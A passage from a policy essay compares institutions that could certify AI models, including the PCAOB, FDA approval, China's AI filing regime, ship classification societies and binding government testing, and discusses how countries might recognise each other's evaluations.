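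In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts are wrong. Judging an audit separately from its outcome is an advantage for AI, because an overseer who reads the evidence behind the audit can find poor work without waiting for a disaster, whereas a government that judges private regulators by outcomes might have to wait for one.

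Inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they inspected in 2024 and in nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Among audits of brokerage firms, the figure for 2025 was 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors choose which audits to examine, so these may be worse than average. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, warns against comparing firms or years for that reason in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. Still, AI auditors have few of the detailed standards and professional exams that accountants have.

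The latest results for the four largest firms look much better. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of their inspected audits in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5%. The next two firms had much higher rates in 2025, at 34% and 33%, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026).

George Kramer, who wrote the Blue Sky post and was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the largest firms improved so much in a year. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget. The board's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant had both worked for Ernst & Young. Firms can privately challenge draft findings, first with the board and then with the SEC. The 2024 reports on the four firms all had the same date, but the 2025 reports were dated up to nine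 weeks apart, and Ernst & Young's was last.

Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings, though he admits that this rests one speculation on another. He calculates that chance would produce such a fall only about once in 14,000 times. But inspectors don't choose audits at random, and a change in how they chose them could also have lowered the rate.

Political appointees could make an overseer of AI auditors more lenient in the same way. But Kramer could question the 2025 results only because the law requires the board to publish them. An AI overseer should have to publish the same kinds of figures, along with how many draft findings it dropped and why. It would also need inspectors who have never worked for the auditors they inspect, and they would be hard to find in so small a field.

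### Approval before release

A drug company must persuade a public authority before it can sell a new medicine. In the United States, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff decide whether controlled trials show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. The company funds the trials and pays an application fee of more than $4 million. The FDA can withdraw its approval if new evidence changes the balance of benefits and risks.

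Even controlled trials can miss harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and the company tests it on 3,000 people, there is a 74% chance that none of them will die from it. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks, and the company withdrew it in 2004. The FDA can also be too slow to approve a good drug. People who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify than the victims of a bad one, so officials have more reason to fear approving too much than too little.

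Approving a general AI model would have a much wider scope than approving a drug, which has a stated use and dose and a formula that stays the same. A general model has countless uses, and its developer keeps changing it. An authority could sensibly approve one version of a model for reading X-rays, but would have far more trouble approving it for everything people might ask of it.

China already puts public AI services through a state procedure before release. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Article 17 of the country's 2023 rules on generative AI requires providers to register and pass a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials call this procedure filing, but it works much like approval. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that the national internet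 regulator may take down a public service that has not filed, and that app stores must check compliance before listing services.

The Cyberspace Administration of China reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 applications that call a model already on file had registered separately with local offices. Every provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so the state's decision also works as a label.

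Developers supply much of the evidence. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that they test their models against a national standard covering 31 risks, or choose an outside assessor to do it. The authorities then run their own tests, so meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the 2025 version of the standard as the de facto benchmark for registering large models.

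Hadfield and Clark report that, under an earlier version of these requirements, a model had to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit is useful because it stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. But a model could still pass after answering one in 20 of the questions it should refuse, which might be tolerable for insults but not for instructions on making nerve gas.

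China's system shows that a state can process many AI services fairly quickly. Beijing officials said in February that they had cut the city's average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Enforcement also looks vigorous. Merits & Tree's law firm digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against violations. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's translators are less sure that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

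China's filing process is a weak verdict on safety, mainly because it mostly assesses political acceptability. ChinaTalk describes the standard as focused on "content security", which includes censorship. A user who sees a filing number learns that the state has accepted how the service handles forbidden topics, but very little about whether it invents medical advice or helps hackers. People interviewed for ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* also repeatedly described the process as poorly formalised and constantly changing. Officials could use the same process to address other dangers, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends.

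### Ship classification societies

In 1760, insurers who met in a London coffee house began a register of the condition of ships to help them decide which to insure and at what price. It grew into Lloyd's Register, the first classification society. Classification societies are private bodies that write technical rules for hulls and machinery. Their surveyors check a ship during construction and then inspect it every year, with a much more thorough survey about every five years.

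Insurers generally won't cover a large ship that has no class certificate from a classification society. Flag states, the countries where owners register their ships, also let these societies carry out many of the inspections that safety treaties require. So one decision by a private body that the shipowner chooses and pays can determine whether the ship gets both insurance and its official papers.

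A classification society can suspend or withdraw a ship's class, but the owner can then look for another society. The tanker *Erika* moved from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998. In December 1999, while its certificates were still valid, it broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts convicted RINA, among others, for carelessness in renewing the ship's certificate, and the country's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

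The *Prestige*, which the American Bureau of Shipping had certified, sank off Spain in 2002 and spilled around three times as much. Spain sued the Bureau in New York and lost because it could not show that the Bureau had been reckless. Victims of a bad ship certificate therefore face the same uncertainty as women with PIP implants.

ITOPF, the tanker owners' body that advises on spills, counted an average of about 25 large spills a year in the 1970s and about two a year in the 2010s, so two disasters don't show that the system as a whole fails. Classification societies don't deserve all the credit for the drop, since governments also required double hulls, inspected foreign ships in port and made owners pay more for spills.

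The classification societies' reforms may be a more useful model for AI than their original design. Leading societies agreed that before a ship switches societies, it must complete any overdue repairs the old one ordered. An AI auditor could likewise refuse a new client until it had seen the previous auditor's open findings. Since 2009, the European Commission has also been able to fine the societies that EU countries use, or withdraw recognition from them.

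Insurers want honest ship surveys because they pay for lost ships, and they would want honest audits of AI agents that could lose customers' money. They would have much less reason to care about audits of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since the losses would exceed any insurance policy and many victims would have nobody to sue.

### A government tester whose verdict binds

Developers voluntarily let American and British government testers examine their unreleased models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An early draft of a US executive order later that year would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government up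 to 90 days with each model.

President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker order on 2 June. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. It also says that nothing in its testing section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

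The order tells the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Companies get significant influence over the definition of a qualifying model, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September. The framework is set to exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to the title of Dahlkamp and colleagues' *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

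In May, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a working group designed with the companies under review is not independent. Hatheway proposes a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with stable funding and their own computing power, that would publish their results. The institutes would make testing more independent, but their influence would be limited because they could not stop a release.

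On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for a stronger system, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Under OpenAI's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would run compulsory tests on the most powerful models before their release.

If Congress made CAISI's verdict binding, taxpayers would fund the tests. CAISI would examine the model itself, with access to classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators lack. It could order a developer to hold back a model or stop offering it. An order would come too late for a model that people had already downloaded, so CAISI would have to test open models before release.

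The greatest danger is that a government would use this power against companies it dislikes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that even the voluntary order had criteria vague enough for the NSA's director to "weaponize" it, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. His worry is reasonable, because the Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

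Congress could reduce the danger by publishing the threshold and the procedure, keeping only the test questions secret, and letting developers appeal to a court that can see the questions. It would also have to give CAISI a right of access. Companies now have little reason to hide problems from government testers because a bad result doesn't block a release, but they would have much more reason if it did.

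### The case against formal recognition

A government could decline to recognise anyone and leave AI companies to publish what they know and pay for the harm they cause. The White House gave part of the argument for this approach in June, saying that oversight of all new models would chill free speech and innovation.

Formal approval may give false assurance and persuade people to stop checking. The *Erika* had its certificates when it broke up, and an oil company had chartered it. But without classification societies, charterers would have had to take the owner's word for the ship's condition or inspect it themselves. The objection is strong against a certificate that declares a model safe in general, but much weaker against one that states a single finding, the model version it covers and an expiry date.

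**Capture.** The PCAOB's recent history suggests that politicians can weaken an overseer as effectively as the firms it inspects. Funding it through a levy didn't prevent this. Publication rules help by making sudden changes visible, but they don't force anyone to reverse them. Splitting the work between several institutions would help more, since a company would have to influence all of them.

**Barriers to entry.** An assessment can cost a small developer almost as much as a large one. Brundage and colleagues guess that a basic audit could cost up to $600,000, which is 12% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 million and 0.006% for one that earns $10 billion. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI supports compulsory tests partly out of business interest, since they would favour large companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

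Governments can exempt small or cheap models, as the White House plans to do for some open ones, but a cheap model can still be dangerous. China's rules help companies that build applications by letting them register their use of a model already on file, but a small company that trains its own model still has to file it. Public money for the tests would help such companies without exempting dangerous models.

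Outside review can be slow. In August 2026, the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the largest firms. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after accepting the application. A company that releases a model every two months would release five in that time. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because it would let developers comply without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop. Testers could save more time by starting during training, as METR's team at Anthropic can. But some tests will still take longer than a company wants to wait, and testers have no real power if the government never allows a delay.

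Liability alone is a poor substitute where the stakes are highest, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and a court acts only after people have been hurt. For a customer service agent that issues wrong refunds, liability and a private certificate may well be enough.

### Which institution should decide which claim?

A developer might claim that it followed its own release procedure, that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and that releasing the model is therefore acceptable. A different institution needs to judge each of these claims.

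An ordinary auditor can check whether the company followed its procedure by examining its records and decisions. An inspector can later read the same files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence. An overseer like the PCAOB therefore fits this claim best. The company could keep paying the auditor, as long as someone else could revoke the auditor's accreditation.

The claim about weapons is also factual, but testing it takes expert attackers and some knowledge that governments keep secret. Someone other than the developer must also set the threshold, or the developer could raise it when a model gets close. A government institute could do this work or check licensed private testers who did it. If testers get dangerous help from the model, the model has crossed the threshold and the developer should have to act. A failed attack proves less, so the institute should report what the testers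 tried without certifying that the model is harmless.

Auditors and testers have no special authority to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even if everyone agreed that a model would speed up medical research but add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year, they could still disagree about releasing it. Most of the people at risk would not be the company's customers. An elected government, or an authority that answers to one, should set the limit on acceptable risk and give its reasons in public. Private regulators can develop ways to measure and reduce the risk.

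Classification societies are suited to checking that a system in use is still in the condition someone approved, a claim the developer's list leaves out. Their surveyors reinspect ships on a schedule, and a shipowner whose certificate lapses loses its insurance. This could work for companies that use AI agents, where insurers pay for many of the losses.

Institutions may disagree about the same model. A company could follow its procedure perfectly and find that its model had crossed the weapons threshold, and the government could still let vetted laboratories use it. If a single certificate covered procedure, threshold and permitted use, a hospital or an insurer could not tell from it which claim had failed.

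| Design | Who decides | Who pays | Evidence | How approval ends | Main failure | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Private regulators, which a government licenses | The regulated company | Results that meet the government's targets | The company loses its regulator's approval, or the regulator loses its licence | Rare disasters don't show which regulators are lax | Risks with frequent, measurable harm |
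| Overseer of auditors (PCAOB) | A board that a government agency appoints | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | The auditor's files | The board revokes the auditor's registration | Politicians can weaken it | The company followed its procedures |
| Approval before sale (FDA) | A public authority | The company, for trials and fees | Controlled trials for a stated use | The authority withdraws approval, or the company withdraws the product | It misses rare harms and delays good products | The risk is acceptable for a stated use |
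| China's registration | The internet regulator and its local offices | The developer, for its own tests | The developer's tests and the authorities' tests | The regulator takes the service down | It mainly checks political content, by an opaque process | The service follows the state's content rules |
| Classification society | A private society, on which insurers and flag states rely | The shipowner | Regular surveys against technical rules | The society suspends or withdraws class | Owners can look for a more lenient society | The system is still in the approved condition |
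| Binding government tester | A public institute | Taxpayers | Attacks on the model itself, with classified knowledge | The institute orders the developer to stop offering the model | The government could misuse it against companies it dislikes | The model has crossed a danger threshold |

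## Would one country's recognition count in another?

An American institute that could stop a dangerous model, or a European body that could approve a safe one, has no authority outside its territory, but developers usually release a model in many countries at once. If ten countries each required a basic audit at $600,000, the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' guess, the developer would pay $6 million. OpenAI could afford that, but the few qualified evaluators would repeat one another's work, and most countries have no institute that could do the audits. Governments face the same problem with other products and rely on one another in three main ways.

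### Accepting data, certificates or rules

A country can accept test data from abroad and still make its own decision. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory in one member country tests a pesticide by an agreed method and under agreed rules of laboratory practice, regulators in the others must accept the data, but each can still ban the pesticide. This requires members to agree on test methods and inspect their own laboratories, but not to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

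Accepting a certificate goes further, because the importing country also leaves the assessment to someone else. The EU and Canada made such an agreement in the 1990s. Each side names assessors on its own territory, who check products against the other side's law. The agreement covers only listed kinds of product. Neither side has to accept the other's standards, but each must trust the other to supervise the assessors it names.

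The third way is to accept the other country's rules as equivalent. Since 1998, shops in New Zealand have been able to sell most goods that are legal in Australia, and vice versa, even where the two countries' requirements differ. This saves companies the most trouble but is the hardest for governments to accept, because each must live with the other's judgement of what is safe, including any later decision to relax the rules.

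Accreditors' recognition of one another does not replace any of these. British notified bodies lost their EU status in January 2021, after Brexit. That month, European Accreditation's *EA Statement on continuing recognition of UKAS under the EA MLA* (2021) confirmed that the region's accreditors still considered results from UKAS-accredited bodies as reliable as those from bodies they had accredited themselves. But where EU law required a notified body, it no longer accepted those results. BSI now assesses medical devices for the EU market through a Dutch company.

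### The Common Criteria precedent

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments accept certificates that other members issue. A country can join only to accept certificates. If it also wants to issue them, it needs a certification scheme and competent laboratories, and experts from existing members must examine the scheme and follow its work on real products. Members repeat these checks from time to time. In March 2023, Qatar's scheme became the 18th with the right to issue certificates, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

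Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but the product isn't necessarily more secure. Members used to accept each other's certificates up to EAL4. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI, unrelated to the British BSI), explains that a new arrangement replaced the old one in September 2014. Members now accept certificates only up to EAL2, unless the evaluators followed a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements for one type of product that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together.

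The members lowered the limit because they wanted comparable results. Without a shared profile, each manufacturer writes its own list of security claims for evaluators to check, and evaluators use more judgement at the higher levels. Two laboratories could therefore issue EAL4 certificates for similar products after doing quite different work. In the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all the members agreed that shared profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable, but two objected to the EAL2 limit. A second version, the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement*, adds the aim of making ordinary commercial products more secure without greatly affecting their price or delaying them.

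atsec (2012), a security testing company, objected that government buyers who wanted to share the cost of certification would be limited to EAL2 for any product without a profile, whatever their needs. The standard itself describes EAL2 as "a low to moderate level of independently assured security". A product may also lack a profile only because it is new. atsec earns money from evaluations and so had an interest in deeper ones, but its point applies strongly to AI. The newest models are the ones other countries most want to know about, and the ones for which evaluators have the fewest agreed tests.

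Countries can also agree to treat individual labels as equivalent. In October 2021 Singapore and Finland agreed to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for household devices. Singapore treats a device with the Finnish label as meeting Level 3 of its own four-level scheme, and Finland accepts Singaporean labels of Level 3 or above. Level 3 is the lowest level at which a laboratory examines the product, so neither government has to rely on a foreign manufacturer's own claims.

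### What exists for AI

Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a body outside the EU can do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The EU's older agreements cover listed products and predate the Act, so Article 39 will probably have little effect until the EU negotiates new ones. An American assessor could avoid the wait by setting up a company in a member state and applying for designation there. Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models such as Claude, so Article 39 doesn't cover them.

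For those models, the closest thing to mutual recognition is joint testing by national institutes. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, formed a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and models in several languages.

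An agreement to accept data would depend on institutes getting similar results from the same model. If two institutes get different results, neither has much reason to accept the other's result for a model it has not tested. The joint testing exercises don't oblige any member to accept another's results.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes also worked together to test a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports. Neither developer needed a favourable result to release its model.

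### The joint statement and the Paris Declaration

In September 2026 Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched a statement on independent evaluation. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, has three demands:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
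- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation".
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The first signatories were leaders or ministers of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, together with the president of the European Commission. By October close to 30 countries had signed, according to the Finnish foreign ministry, cited by Jefferson Public Radio. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan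 and India had not signed by 22 September.

Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting in October, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, and experts from interested countries are now due to discuss possible international mechanisms. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime. Its signatories also don't promise to accept one another's evaluations.

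Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November, with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and agree to publish findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also see a role for the institutes' network in making results easier to compare and easier for other countries to access.

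Those are sensible first steps towards accepting each other's data. The developers promise less, only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. OpenAI could probably do that without giving its evaluators any more access than they have now. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

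David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California's to get the largest companies to follow the joint statement. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects an international framework to be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. Lametti's coalition could require an evaluation before companies can sell in its markets, which is a credible threat if the EU takes part. But O'Shaughnessy is probably right about testing before release, because the US government has far more power than Canada's or Finland's to make OpenAI allow testing of an unreleased model.

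### An Illinois audit in California and the EU

Suppose that in spring 2029, under the laws as they now stand, an auditor completes a large developer's yearly audit for Illinois. The auditor finds that the developer followed its own safety framework and reports that one version of the model wrongly answered 10 of 2,000 dangerous requests. The developer wants to use the same audit in California and the EU.

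| What the developer offers | In California | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's standing in Illinois | Does not carry over. The auditor must register to sell covered audits, and apply separately to become an IVO | Does not carry over to a notified body's work. The Code of Practice lets a company choose its own qualified evaluators, so the auditor might serve as one |
| The finding that the developer followed its framework | Probably useful, because SB 53 also requires developers to follow their published frameworks | Supporting evidence only, because the developer must show that it has reduced systemic risks |
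| The test result | Useful for the version tested | Useful for the version tested, but the AI Office can question it |
| Legal effect | Relevant in a lawsuit over harm if the audit followed a standard the state has identified | No presumption of conformity |

SB 813's rule on reusing similar audits should help in California, but it saves the developer little for now because the state doesn't yet require an audit. The rule would matter much more if the legislature adopted the November recommendations, and officials would then have to decide what "similar" means. An auditor chosen by the developer, whose report the state sees only with redactions, is a poor match for a licensed verifier that reports to the state in full. A federal law overriding the states' audit rules could make the question moot.

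In the EU, the developer could give the AI Office the Illinois audit report along with its other evidence. If the developer also sold an emotion-recognition product that needed a notified body's certificate, the notified body could read the report but would have to reach its own conclusion.

An audit's evidence is therefore easier to reuse in another country than its verdict. If the developer asked the auditor at the outset to record the exact model version, settings and scoring rules, and to test against the Code's list of risks as well as the Illinois requirements, it might need only a short supplement for Europe instead of a second audit.

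### Shopping for the easiest country

Mutual recognition lets a developer choose among countries as well as assessors. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 systems, a system certified by the strict assessor had about a 96% chance of being safe. Suppose a second country joins, its assessor passes 95% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones, and every rejected developer applies there next. Of the 270 unsafe systems that the strict assessor rejected, about 257 then get a certificate. A system with a certificate from either country now has about a 71% chance of being safe, barely above the 70% for a system nobody has assessed.

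Governments may also want lenient assessors, because a country with one successful AI company has reason to protect it. The CCRA partly deals with this by having members examine one another's schemes. Under the AI Act, notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they refuse or withdraw. An international arrangement could combine the two and make developers declare any refusals elsewhere. A government could still favour its own company, but other governments could more easily notice the favouritism and stop accepting that government's certificates.

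### Results that governments keep secret

The Paris signatories agreed to publish only "non-sensitive findings", which will leave out much of the work on weapons. A report that explained how testers got a model to help with a nerve agent would be a guide for attackers. American agencies are building a classified benchmark for a similar reason. A regulator in Kenya might therefore learn that American testers had found a model acceptable without being able to see why.

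Small groups of countries can share more with each other. After the CCRA members lowered their limit to EAL2, a group of European countries called SOG-IS went on recognising smart-card certificates at much higher levels, and its experts met to compare attacks they did not publish. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary has proposed an EU team of independent evaluators with security clearance, and that Finland and Estonia want Europe to be able to assess the most advanced models itself. A country with that ability would depend less on foreign assessments and could better judge which of them to trust.

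Two institutes could check each other's skill by both testing an older model that they know well. If they found the same dangerous abilities, each would have a reason to trust the other's result for a new model without seeing its test questions. An institute could also publish the model version, the number of testers, the hours they spent and the access they had, to help outside readers tell a serious attempt from a cursory one.

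Governments should find it easier to accept another country's finding that a model is dangerous than its finding that a model is safe. If one government's testers got working weapons instructions from a model, other governments would have good reason to act before seeing the details, unless they suspected that government of trying to hurt a foreign competitor. If the testers tried and failed, that would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe.
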